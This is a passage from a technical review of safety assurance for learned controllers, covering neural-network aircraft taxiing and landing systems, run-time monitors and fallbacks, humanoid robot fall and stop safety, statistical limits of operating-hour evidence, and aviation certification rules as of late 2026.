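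Taxiways curve and branch, so a controller also needs the aircraft's position on the airport, which TaxiNet doesn't estimate. Prince, Bruvik and colleagues developed a camera-based backup for satellite navigation that estimates this position, but so far they have tested it only in simulation (*Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation*, 2026).

Their network marks which pixels of each image show a taxiway centreline, a hold-short line (where aircraft wait before entering a runway) or pavement. A second program keeps a running estimate of the aircraft's position. At each step it uses an airport map to draw what the camera would show from five possible positions, compares the drawings with the network's output, and corrects the estimate.

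In 60 simulated test runs at Ohio University Airport, the position estimate had a median error of 7 cm sideways and just under 2 m along the taxiway. But in nine runs, the final estimate was at least 10 m from the true position. Most of these failures happened on long, straight stretches with no markings in view, where the picture looks much the same from every position.

The 7 cm figure is also partly due to the set-up. Each run starts with the position estimate at the aircraft's true position and a sideways uncertainty of only 10 cm, and other sensors supply the heading. All the images show the same airport between 9 am and 3 pm. Prince and colleagues consider tests on real camera images the most urgent next step.

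As of late 2026, no learned taxi controller appears to be in certified service. The agenda for EASA's AI conference (EASA, 2025) lists Boeing's system as an "investigation". Boeing planned more laboratory tests and field demonstrations before a possible test on a jetliner. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first European approvals to be for systems that warn of runway overruns, followed by traffic detection systems, neither of which steers the aircraft.

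### Kicking a 64.5 kg humanoid

Papers on humanoids usually report success rates from thousands of simulated runs and far fewer trials on the robot. *ReLoco* gives full counts for both. It describes a single policy trained to walk, run and get up after falls on the Tiangong 3.0.

In simulation, the policy got the robot up from random fallen positions in 96.80% of 1,250 trials. In another 1,250 trials, a force of 1,600 to 2,000 newtons hit the moving robot for 0.3 seconds, which would change the speed of a free 64.5 kg mass by 7 to 9 m/s. The policy succeeded in 96.96% of these trials, where success meant getting the robot up after it fell and returning it to the commanded speed.

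The researchers then kicked the real robot 68 times.

| Outcome of the kick | While standing | While walking | While running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed up | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 |
| Fell and got up | 34 | 1 | 3 | 38 |
| Hardware protection ended the trial | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| All kicks | 47 | 10 | 11 | 68 |

The robot got up after all 38 falls in which the policy stayed in control. This is consistent with the simulated result but doesn't show that the real robot is more reliable, since even with a true failure rate of 3%, 38 successes in a row would happen about 30% of the time. By the 3/n rule, the real failure rate is below about 8% with 95% confidence.

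In nine of the 68 trials, the robot's hardware protection cut in immediately, so those trials don't show whether the policy would have coped. Leaving them out is reasonable when judging the policy, but they matter for the safety of anyone standing next to the robot, because the policy was no longer controlling it. Across all 68 trials, the robot stayed up or got up in 59 (87%).

The researchers did not measure the force of the kicks, so the trials can't show the largest push the robot withstands, and the real and simulated rates can't be compared directly.

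Getting up after a fall is useful for the robot's work, but it doesn't protect bystanders from the fall. In 30 timed trials, the robot was lying on the ground just under a second after the kick, on average, which is all the time a person beside it would have to move away. It took another 2.6 seconds on average to stand up.

The adversarially trained G1, described in the section on simulator searches, went through more physical trials. It succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, but that result is still compatible with a real failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. It did better in simulation, but the simulated and real courses differed, so the simulator's inaccuracy may explain only part of the gap.

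### Digit's 65,000 hours

Commercial robots run for far longer than laboratory ones. Agility Robotics makes the humanoid Digit, whose previous version was known for stacking plastic bins. By September 2026, Agility was operating in nine customer facilities, including ones belonging to Schaeffler, GXO Logistics and Toyota. It had logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

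The total is good evidence that humanoids can do paid work, but much weaker evidence that learned balance control is safe, because it comes without a count of falls, emergency stops or injuries. It also doesn't show which parts of Digit's balance control are learned, or for how many of those hours a neural network kept the robot upright.

Earlier versions of Digit had to work behind physical barriers. Agility had only just unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers, so nearly all of the 65,000 hours must come from robots kept apart from people. Claims Journal adds that legged humanoids are less predictable than similar wheeled robots and pose a bigger risk to people nearby.

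A total from any other maker would have the same weaknesses without more detail. To judge safety, an outsider would need the hours run on each software version, the number and causes of falls, how often staff stepped in, and how long people spent within reach of the robot.

### What hours without an accident can show

The 3/n rule also applies to operating hours, provided that dangerous events happen independently and at a constant rate. After n hours without a dangerous event, the rate is below 3/n per hour with 95% confidence.

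The table applies the rule to the records in this section and to the limits in aviation and machinery rules. Airbus and Agility have not published counts of dangerous events, so the results in their rows assume there were none. The *ReLoco* row is for falls, because the robot walked outdoors for about ten minutes in total without falling.

| Hours without an event | Upper limit on the rate per hour |
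|---|---|
| 10 minutes (*ReLoco*, outdoor walking) | 18 |
| 500 (Optimate) | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| 65,000 (Digit) | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 million | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ |

For Digit, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous events is one in about 22,000 hours, or two and a half years of continuous running. This is 46 times the highest rate that performance level d allows for a safety function. The true rate could be far lower, but there are too few operating hours to show this. If there had been one dangerous event, the upper limit would rise to 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

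A fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would collect three million hours in five months, so a large maker could realistically demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁶. The same fleet would take about 400 years to collect the three billion hours needed for aviation's strictest limit, so operating experience alone can't show that a system meets that limit before it enters wide use.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for machines that wear. If 100 robots had each worked 650 hours, the record would contain no evidence about a joint that typically fails after 2,000 hours.

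Hours at the same site aren't fully independent either. The robot walks on the same floor and repeats much the same tasks, so another thousand hours there may add little evidence. For hazards that vary between sites, the relevant sample size is the nine sites rather than the 65,000 hours. For example, some warehouses might have a floor coating that makes Digit slip. If none of the nine sites had it, and they were a random sample, up to 28% of other sites could still have it.

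Hours behind barriers can measure only how often the robot falls. The risk to a worker also depends on how often someone is within reach when it falls and how likely the fall is to injure them. For example, if Digit had fallen 65 times, its fall rate would be about one per 1,000 hours, and 65 falls would be enough to make that estimate fairly precise. If a worker were then within reach a tenth of the time, a fall near a person would happen about once every 10,000 hours.

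Even the fall rate may change once the barriers are gone. People can bump into the robot or leave things on the floor where it is about to step. Digit 5 also stops or sits down when someone comes too close (see "Monitors and fallback controllers during operation"), and it has to keep its balance each time.

### When the software changes

An operating record applies only to the version of the network that produced it. Fremont and colleagues found with TaxiNet that retraining can worsen a network's performance in situations where nobody meant to change it, and a long record with the old network would not reveal this.

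Suppose 65,000 accident-free hours came from 13 successive versions of a balance controller, each used for 5,000 hours. If the changes between versions were large enough to make them independent, only the last 5,000 hours would apply to the current version. The upper limit on its accident rate would then be 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 13 times the limit from all 65,000 hours.

Frequent updates also restrict how low a rate of dangerous events a maker can demonstrate from operating hours. If the fleet of 1,000 robots received a newly trained network every month, each version would collect about 600,000 hours before being replaced. Even without a dangerous event, those hours would only bring the upper limit on the rate down to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

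Operating hours logged before a change to the network usually still provide some useful evidence. If only the network has changed, evidence about batteries or floor conditions still applies, and a minor change may leave most of the network's behaviour intact. Engineers can feed recorded sensor data to the old and new networks, compare their commands, and test again where the differences are large. Small differences are reassuring but not conclusive, because even a slightly different command changes the robot's next state, and the recording doesn't contain what the sensors would have read in that state.

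Hardware changes also weaken a record. Digit 5 has redesigned legs and carries about 50 pounds instead of 35, and both changes affect balance directly. Daedalean's flight trials have a similar limitation because the test aircraft had a slower computer than the planned product, and its detector for unfamiliar images was unfinished and switched off. However, all 18 approaches across both flights tested the same fixed network.

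## Monitors and fallback controllers during operation

Engineers use searches, proofs and trials to try to show in advance that a learned controller will behave well. They add run-time assurance in case it doesn't. While the machine is in use, a monitor checks for signs that the learned controller is going wrong. If it raises an alarm, a switch hands control to a fallback controller that is simple enough to verify, so nobody has to verify the neural network. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, has covered designs of this kind since 2017.

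Engineers still have to prove that the monitor will raise the alarm while the fallback can still succeed, and that the fallback will work from every state in which the switch might activate it.

Suppose a taxiing aircraft's fallback is to brake, and its monitor checks one image per second. In the earlier braking example, an aircraft travelling at 5 m/s and pointing 10° away from the centreline moved about 1 m further sideways before it stopped. Waiting up to a second for the alarm can add almost another metre. The monitor therefore has to trigger braking at 8 m to keep the aircraft within 10 m of the centreline. No alarm at that angle comes early enough to keep it within Boeing's 1.5 m, even if the aircraft starts on the centreline, so the monitor would also have to limit the heading error. At 25 knots and the same angle, the aircraft moves 9.4 m sideways during the wait and the braking,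 which is almost the whole distance from the centreline to the runway's edge.

The main advantage of run-time assurance is that failure rates multiply. Suppose the learned controller fails once in 100 hours, and the monitor and fallback together fail to handle one such failure in 1,000. The aircraft then exceeds its limits once in 100,000 hours, which is the FAA's figure for a "major" failure. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the one-in-1,000 rate takes about 3,000 deliberately induced faults, all handled successfully, whereas demonstrating the overall rate directly takes 300,000 hours of taxiing. But the induced faults have to resemble real ones. If the monitor uses the same camera image as the network, low sun may cause both to fail, and the monitor would then miss far more than one real fault in 1,000.

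### Blocking unsafe steering commands

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) demonstrated this architecture on a neural network taxiing application, because existing methods could not verify or certify such software. The demonstration was meant to show how several technologies could work together, not to measure how often the combination fails. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), He and Schumann combine a monitor with SYSAI, their statistical analysis framework. The analysis supports EASA's assurance objectives for machine learning, and the monitoring architecture adds ways to reduce risk during operation.

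Monitoring an aircraft during taxiing is difficult because the network's estimate may itself be wrong. For example, an alarm based on the estimated cross-track error can't detect a constant bias in that estimate. Several methods therefore replace the single estimate with a set of positions where the aircraft might be.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* builds this set with conformal prediction, a statistical method that doesn't require knowledge of the network's internal workings. It divides the aircraft's possible positions into 15 states, from five ranges of cross-track error and three of heading error, and the network gives each state a probability. The researchers kept 15% of their 5,500 images for calibration and recorded the probability the network gave to the true state in each. If, for example, that probability was at least 8% in 95% of these images, the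 set would include every state that gets at least 8% during operation. For a new image from the same source, the set contains the true state with a probability of about 95%. Engineers can choose a higher figure, but this makes the sets larger.

The next component is a shield, which blocks risky commands. For each state and each command (turn left, turn right or go straight on), a model checker calculates in advance how likely the aircraft is to fail within the next few steps, assuming it steers as well as possible after that command. The shield allows a command only if this risk is below a chosen limit for every state in the set. For example, if the network gives 70% to "slightly left", 20% to "centred" and 10% to "far left", the shield blocks a left turn because the aircraft may already be far left.

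If the set contains states that need opposite corrections, the shield may block every command. Something else, such as the brakes or a pilot, then has to take over. The paper does not cover that step, but it notes that a shield that blocks every command gives a useful warning.

The researchers tested the shield on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures, but the robot got stuck much more often. At 95%, the robot completed more runs than it did with a shield that used the network's single estimate.

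At 95% confidence per image, 79% of runs with 30 images include at least one image whose set leaves out the true state, if the misses are independent. The paper proves a limit on the failure rate of a whole run only for a system with perfect perception that never gets stuck, and that limit is loose. If the shield permits a 10% risk at each step, the limit over 30 steps is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. Lowering it to 1% would require a permitted risk of about one in 3,000 per step.

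The guarantee for each image also assumes that new images come from the same mix of positions as the calibration images. The shield breaks this assumption because it changes where the aircraft goes. The researchers propose collecting new calibration images with the shield switched on, recalibrating, and repeating, but they have not yet tested whether this restores the guarantee.

The shield in Scarbro and Mangal's *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses information from earlier images. It keeps a probability for each state and updates these probabilities with every new estimate, using a table of error rates like the one in Păsăreanu and colleagues' taxiing analysis, but with a range for each rate. The shield computes every set of probabilities that these ranges allow, and it permits a command only if that command is sufficiently likely to be safe under all of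 them.

The paper includes a small numerical example, which also works for taxiing. Suppose the aircraft is left of the line with a probability of 40% to 60%, and the network now reports "left". It reports "left" 70% to 90% of the time when the aircraft really is on the left, and 20% to 40% of the time when it is on the right. In the least favourable case, the probability that the aircraft is on the left is

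(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%.

In the best case it is 87%. If a right turn is safe only from the left side, a shield that requires 60% blocks the turn.

Scarbro and Mangal simulated 200 runs of 20 steps for each shield. The table gives each shield's results at the setting where it had the fewest failures. The first two rows use error rates measured on TaxiNet, and the last two use the error rates of the Turtlebot's network.

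| Network | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Interval model | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| TaxiNet | Same method without ranges | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Turtlebot | Interval model | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Turtlebot | Conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |

The conformal shield has the fewest failures because it stops nearly every run. When its setting is chosen to complete as many runs as possible, it completes 25%, and nearly all the other runs fail. The version without ranges completes 38% on the same measure.

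All of these results fall far short of what an aircraft needs. The model is coarse, the network is often wrong, and a shield can't supply information that the images don't contain. At a threshold of 95%, about 66% of the simulated TaxiNet runs stayed safe for 20 steps, but the proved lower bound on the probability of doing so is only 36%.

The ranges solve one of the conformal shield's problems, because an error rate for a given position doesn't depend on how often the aircraft is there. Like Păsăreanu and colleagues' tables, though, they don't account for changed conditions.

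### A filter against altered images

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) obtains the set of possible positions by proof, assuming that an attacker can change each pixel by up to 2.1% of the brightness range. At every step, a neural network verifier of the kind used in the taxiing proofs bounds the estimates the network could have produced from the unaltered image. The filter then widens these bounds by the largest error the network makes without an attack.

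A calculation done in advance gives all the states from which the aircraft can stay on the runway despite the worst disturbances. If the normal steering command would keep the aircraft within these states from every position it might be in, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the command that gives the best result for the worst of those positions.

The researchers tested the filter with the small TaxiNet at 5 m/s, using images from X-Plane. From the same starting position, the attack steered the aircraft over the runway's edge without the filter but not with it. For a few metres of the filtered run, the set of possible positions extended past the edge, but the filter commanded a full right turn, which was correct for all of them. None of 100,000 simulated courses consistent with the images left the runway. Each step took 0.032 seconds to compute, within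 the 0.1 seconds between commands.

Unlike the shields, *GUARDIAN* can always issue a command, so it doesn't leave the aircraft stuck. However, it steers more harshly, including turns that may be unnecessary given the aircraft's true position.

The proof holds only if one steering direction is right for every possible position that is close to danger. If an image is so ambiguous that the aircraft could be near either edge, turning away from one edge could take it off the other. The filter has to check for this during operation, and the guarantee no longer holds when the check fails. The engineers also have to know the largest error the network normally makes. If a low sun causes a larger one, the true position may lie outside the set of possible positions, and the proof no longer applies.

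### Checking an estimate against the runway's shape

A monitor can also test a network's output against facts that don't come from training. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor for an aircraft approaching a runway. The network finds the runway's four corners in the image and gives an uncertainty for each. A second program calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, then works out where the corners should appear from there. If the calculated corners differ from the network's by much more than the stated uncertainties, the monitor rejects the image.

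GPS receivers use a similar check to detect a faulty satellite. The check works because the four corners give eight coordinates, two more than the six numbers needed to describe the aircraft's position and orientation.

In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No camera position fits both those corners and the runway's known length. When the researchers introduced the same error into all their validation images, the monitor's scores for the altered images were clearly separate from its scores for the normal ones.

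The network's own uncertainty estimate would not have been enough, since a network can report low uncertainty and still be badly wrong on an unfamiliar image. But Valentin and colleagues point out that the geometric check weakens when the errors at the corners are related. If all four corners shift together in a way that matches another camera position, they remain consistent and the monitor can't detect the error. TaxiNet can't be checked this way because it outputs only two numbers and both are needed. A version that located the centreline and both runway edges separately would provide redundant information to check, since the runway's width is known.

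The uncertainties also have to be about the right size. If they are too small, the monitor rejects good images. The uncertainties were slightly too small on the validation images, and the researchers suggest enlarging them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

A false alarm can make a taxiing aircraft stop unnecessarily on a runway that other aircraft are using. Suppose a monitor checks one image per second and wrongly rejects one in 1,000. If these errors are independent, the aircraft has a 45% chance of at least one needless stop in a ten-minute taxi. Engineers could make such stops very rare by requiring three rejected images in a row, but this would delay a justified alarm by two seconds. In that time, an aircraft pointing 10° off the line moves another 1.7 m sideways.

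### Finding out when a humanoid can stop

A humanoid collapses without power, so its emergency stop has to be another controller. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a stop works. The paper's fallback controller brings a Unitree G1 to a standing posture with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. A neural network estimates, from the robot's current state, how likely the robot is to reach this posture without a fall or a collision.

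To train the monitor, the researchers recorded the states of a real robot while it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. They loaded these states into a simulator, triggered the stop from each one and noted the outcome. Stopping was fairly safe while the robot walked. It was dangerous while the robot stood picking up or putting down the object, because the arms could hit something on their way to the stopping posture even if the robot kept its balance.

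In five new runs with the real robot, the monitor flagged 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail, but it also gave false alarms in 30.0% of those from which a stop would succeed. The correct answers again came from simulated stops, so the test measures how well the monitor predicts the simulator's results from real data, not whether the real robot would have stopped safely.

Sun and colleagues reply that false alarms are much less harmful than missed ones. That is reasonable here, because a false alarm triggers a stop from a state in which stopping works. The threshold still needs a generous margin, so that the monitor triggers a stop while it is still likely to succeed.

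In simulation, the strictest threshold caught 99.4% of unsafe states but accepted only 62% of safe ones. In the researchers' own assessment, a detection rate above 99% satisfies SIL 2, an industrial reliability rating. However, the detection rate is a share of simulated states, not a rate of dangerous failures per hour (see "What safety standards require of humanoids").

In their tests, the monitor also did worse in some conditions outside its training data. Changing the joints' damping and motor settings made little difference, but on simulated floors with more grip than in training, it caught 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%. The extra grip stops the feet from sliding a little during a sudden stop, so the robot tips over their edges, which rarely happened in the training data. Chen and colleagues' fall-warning network similarly missed far more dangers on the real robot than in simulation.

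### Falling with less damage

If the robot can no longer stay up, a fallback can still influence how it lands. *SafeFall* adds a fall predictor and a protective policy to the G1's normal walking controller. There is no exact moment when a fall becomes unavoidable, so the researchers trained the predictor on only part of each simulated fall. They labelled the first two thirds as safe and the last 0.2 seconds before impact as falling, and left out the part in between. The predictor gave an average warning of 0.41 seconds. Training on the whole fall instead cut the warning to 0.18 seconds and made false alarms about six times as frequent.

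The predictor wrongly flagged 0.06% of stable states. It runs 50 times a second, so at that rate it would wrongly flag 108 of the 180,000 states it checks each hour. The true number of needless falls would be much lower, because wrongly flagged states tend to occur together and the simulated robots were under heavy disturbance. On the real robot, gentle pushes caused no false alarms. If engineers want at most one needless fall in 1,000 hours, they can accept only about one false alarm in 180 million states. Labelling only the last 0.1 seconds as falling reduces the false alarm rate to 0.04%, but also shortens the warning to 0.29 seconds.

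The protective policy learns from a score that penalises forces on the robot, with by far the largest penalty for blows to the head and hands. The robot usually pulls in its legs to lower its pelvis, braces with its elbows and turns its hands away from the ground. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was 68% lower than when the walking policy carried on. It was 59% lower than with damped joints, which is a fairer comparison because any robot could use this simple fallback. On the real robot, the peak impulse was 22% lower than with damping. The method works only on flat or nearly flat ground, but the researchers note that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage.

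*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents VAPS, a system that protects robots during flips. A robot that can no longer complete a flip may still be able to land on its feet, so VAPS has an abort policy as an intermediate option between continuing and a protective fall. One network estimates the chance that the robot will avoid a fall over the next second if it continues the flip, and another estimates the same chance if it aborts. VAPS continues while the first estimate is above 0.2. Below that, it aborts if the second estimate is above 0.87, and otherwise it chooses the protective fall. It repeats the check during an abort, so it can still switch to the protective fall if the abort is failing.

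The researchers simulated a G1 doing front flips under strong disturbances.

| Fallback | Completed the flip | Fell | Head hit the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Abort only | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Protective fall only | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Both (VAPS) | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

The share of flips completed drops by only 2.5 percentage points. In a separate test, the monitor detected 91.7% of falls, an average of 0.42 seconds ahead. The best warning time from a *SafeFall*-type predictor trained on the same data was 0.32 seconds.

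The hardware trials used another humanoid, the LimX Oli, doing side flips. The monitor judged all 13 recorded trials correctly, but only eight of these were successful flips, so its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 31%. In 18 trials of the whole system, the chosen policy achieved its aim 15 times, which is consistent with a success rate from 59% to 96%. When the researchers triggered the fallbacks by hand, the abort worked in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective fall kept the head and hands safe in 12 of 16. The protective fall had been more reliable in simulation, even under the strongest disturbances.

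*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) trains a single policy to prevent falls, soften the impact and get up again, which removes the risk of switching controllers too late. Ju and colleagues tried several single networks for their flips, including some that learned from ideal switching decisions. The one that protected the head best still hit it in 10.1% of runs, compared with 1.6% for VAPS, and completed fewer flips. The networks had learned how to fall but not when to abandon the flip. Separate parts are also easier to test and replace. If the flip policy changes, only its own predictor needs retraining, although every new policy then needs a newly tested monitor.

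Padding can protect a robot without an alarm. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes a humanoid with soft protective parts, which the researchers tested by cutting its power while it danced and in mid-air during a forward flip. They also trained it to land on the protected parts. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable solution, but the robot learned to fall well by imitating example movements. Repeated trials caused no structural damage. The researchers expect to need many more examples before this training works across a wide range of falls.

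### People beside the robot

These methods protect the robot, but they may not be best for someone standing next to it. *SafeFall*'s score penalises a blow to the robot's head 1,000 times as heavily as one to its shin, but adds no extra penalty for hitting a person. An elbow extended to brace the fall could hit someone, and the robot's full weight still comes down.

The VAPS results quantify the conflict. Of the four versions, the full system does the least damage to the robot's head. A bystander would probably prefer the version that only aborts, because the robot falls in 7.4% of runs, compared with 26.1% for the full system. The full system tries to land the robot on its feet only when it estimates a high chance of success, so it gives up on many landings that would have worked. Engineers could lower that threshold when people are close, but some falls would then be harder. Nobody appears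 to have tested this, or trained a robot to avoid a person during a protective fall.

The designers' best reply is that people should be out of the robot's reach before it falls. Ju and colleagues note that VAPS can also respond to a stop request from an operator or from a system that monitors the workspace.

Agility takes this approach with Digit 5. The company says that the robot stops, moves to avoid people or sits down when it detects them nearby, and that a safety controller separate from the main controller supervises these responses. Agility is the only source for this description, and its operating record can't confirm it because the robots have worked almost entirely behind barriers.

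Sitting is a sensible fallback for a humanoid. It lowers the centre of mass, so a fall would release less energy, and a seated robot needs little or no active balancing. But sitting down takes time. If a robot 1.7 m tall needs half a second to detect a person and two seconds to sit, and the person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s, it has to detect them from about 5.5 m away to be seated before they are close enough for a fall to reach them. If someone steps out from behind a shelf 2 m away, the robot can't sit down in time, and stopping leaves it standing, so it can still fall.

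A separate safety controller protects against faults in the main controller only to the extent that it can work without the main controller. For example, it can independently command the robot to sit, but if the main controller's balance software has to carry out the movement, a fault in that software can still make the robot fall, possibly when a person is closest.

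## What aviation authorities require

A monitor and a fallback can reduce what engineers have to prove about a neural network, but an aviation authority must still approve the whole system before it enters service. For software, applicants normally follow DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA and EASA accept.

### How aircraft software gets approved

Engineers first list how each function could fail and how bad the result would be. The worst result sets the software's assurance level: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. Higher levels require more tests, reviews and checks by people who didn't write the code. DO-178C doesn't require a failure rate, because software doesn't wear out. The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to the failure condition as a whole, and authorities accept a rigorous process instead of a failure rate for the software's part in it.

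At level C and above, every line of code must trace to a requirement. The rule that steers a taxiing aircraft fits easily. Its formula is the requirement, one line of code calculates it, and a tester can enter a cross-track error of 5 m and a heading error of 10° and check that the output is −8.1°. The tests must also execute every line, which exposes untested code and code that serves no requirement.

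### Where a trained network doesn't fit

No engineer chose any of the more than two million parameters in the industrial version of TaxiNet, and nobody can identify the ones that implement "ignore tyre marks". Executing every line of code also proves little, because the program repeats much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single image exercises nearly all of the code.

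*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes a deeper problem with verifying a network against its specification. The specification is usually a set of examples, which gives the right answer only for those examples. Even if the specification were complete, training doesn't guarantee that the network meets it, so verification may fail because the network doesn't behave exactly as specified.

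A centreline-tracking network's output is easy to specify as a distance in metres and an angle in degrees, but its input is difficult to specify. A requirement can state the width and colour of the paint, but the network also has to work when the paint is under a puddle, worn away or obscured by the aircraft's own shadow, and no list of such cases is complete.

Still, much of the system can follow existing rules. Balduzzi and colleagues separate the requirements for their landing system into those on the program that runs the network and those on what the network has learned. "Finish each calculation in under 5 milliseconds" is an ordinary software requirement, which DO-178C covers. "Identify runways in images with a contrast between 25 and 95" is a requirement on the data and needs a new kind of evidence. The rules for version control and quality assurance apply unchanged.

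### The rules in late 2026

EASA has published the most detailed guidance on that new evidence. The guidance classifies AI by the role people play. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 as assistance to a human, Level 2 as automatic decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 as operation with little or no human intervention. A display that shows a pilot the distance to the centreline would be Level 1. Boeing's "auto taxi" resembles Level 2 when a crew is watching and would be Level 3 without a crew.

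EASA's concept papers set out what it expects at each level. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA released a proposed Issue 3 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, the usual method for training humanoids to balance. Level 3 is the more important addition for taxiing, because TaxiNet learns from labelled images, a technique the earlier issues already addressed.

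EASA's concept papers are non-binding guidance, but the agency has applied the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product whose design the existing rules don't cover. EASA is also preparing binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. It intends them as a general framework that could later extend to other parts of aviation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would write the framework into the rules for each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency as moving towards such requirements.

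The industry standard for machine learning in aviation is late. SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies behind many aviation standards, merged their AI committees in 2019. In 2021 the joint committee published a review of why existing standards don't suit machine learning, and it expected to finish a replacement process by the end of 2022. The new standard is numbered ARP6983 (formerly AS6983) at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) still described it as forthcoming.

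The FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and sets no requirements for applicants to meet. It favours starting with low-risk uses, and it distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from ones that keep learning in service. TaxiNet is a fixed network, the kind that is much easier to assess. The industry document *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, October 2026) cites this first version and describes both the FAA's and EASA's guidance as still evolving.

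An applicant with a learned taxi controller would therefore have to agree much of the evidence with the authority case by case.

### The W-shaped process in a landing system

Conventional development follows a V-shaped process in which engineers work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up through tests at each level. EASA and the company Daedalean added a second V for the machine-learned part, making the process W-shaped. Balduzzi and colleagues' report for the FAA applies this process to Daedalean's landing system and shows what each step involves.

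The first descent starts with the data. The developers collect images that match the operating conditions specified in the requirements. Daedalean used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports. Labelling each one took about 20 seconds, or about 1,100 hours for the whole set. The developers could accept or reject a batch of labels after inspecting a sample, but they couldn't correct it themselves. The company also recorded which flight and which version of each tool had produced every file, so that an auditor can trace a trained network back to its images.

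Balduzzi and colleagues checked the image set's coverage by dividing the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes, and found images in about 700. Most of the empty boxes were dangerous flying positions. The set also had too few images of bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 m. Simulated images can fill such gaps, but then the evidence depends on how realistic they are.

Before training, the developers have to fix the measures of success and their target values. They then train one network after another, compare them on validation images, and choose the best. Because they use the validation images to make that choice, the final score has to come from a third set, the test images, which they have not yet used.

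If developers set aside test images at random, many will be near-copies of training images taken a fraction of a second earlier or later, so the test can understate the network's errors on new runways. One version of Daedalean's network had a typical error of 1.6 pixels in locating the near end of the runway on images chosen this way, but 17.3 pixels on runways that were missing from the training set. The network's estimate of its own uncertainty was also wrong on the new runways. About 68% of errors should have been within the stated uncertainty, but only 27% were. A monitor that relies on this estimate would be least reliable on new runways, where the network's errors are largest.

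In the middle of the W-shaped process, developers verify the trained network on the test images and study its worst errors and which parts of the image it uses. Daedalean used validation images instead of the test set because the system was still at the design stage.

In the second descent, engineers move the network to the aircraft's computer. They may round its parameters or remove some of them to save memory and time, and the new hardware may calculate slightly differently, so they have to repeat the accuracy tests on it and also check speed and memory use. Daedalean's flights don't cover this step because they used an ordinary graphics processor and experimental software, neither built to certification standards. Finally, an independent check confirms that nobody used the test images during development and that the data match the requirements.

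Balduzzi and colleagues also estimate that a statistical guarantee based on, for example, a million new images would require 46 hours of flying with a runway in view and about six weeks of work by 20 annotators. The formula for the guarantee treats the images as independent. An approach lasts about 90 seconds, so the million images would come from about 1,850 approaches. If the network handled all of these without failure, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below about 0.16% per approach, a far weaker bound than the number of images suggests.

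### How the pilot's role changes the level

The same landing network needs very different levels of assurance depending on how its output is used. If it only advises a pilot in clear daylight, Balduzzi and colleagues class undetected wrong guidance as major, which requires level C, because the pilot can see the runway and correct the approach. If the output goes straight to an autopilot with nobody on board, the same error could make it fly the aircraft into the ground, so it is classed as catastrophic and requires level A. A wrong output that another system detects is minor, provided the aircraft has another way to land.

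For taxiing, leaving an empty runway at 5 m/s might be classed as major, which means level C, and near ground crew it could be classed as hazardous, which means level B. This matters because, according to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have reconciled machine learning with conventional assurance only up to level C, and only for a few applications. One of these is a network that reads runway signs, a task fairly similar to centreline tracking. Existing methods may therefore be enough to assure slow taxiing on a clear runway.

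A pilot on board doesn't automatically lower the level. EASA says that having a human "in the loop" is not enough without a workable role, suitable alerts and training. If the aircraft points 10° away from the centreline at 5 m/s, it drifts 1.7 m before a pilot who needs two seconds to notice and react can correct it, which is more than Boeing's limit.

### A checklist for centreline tracking

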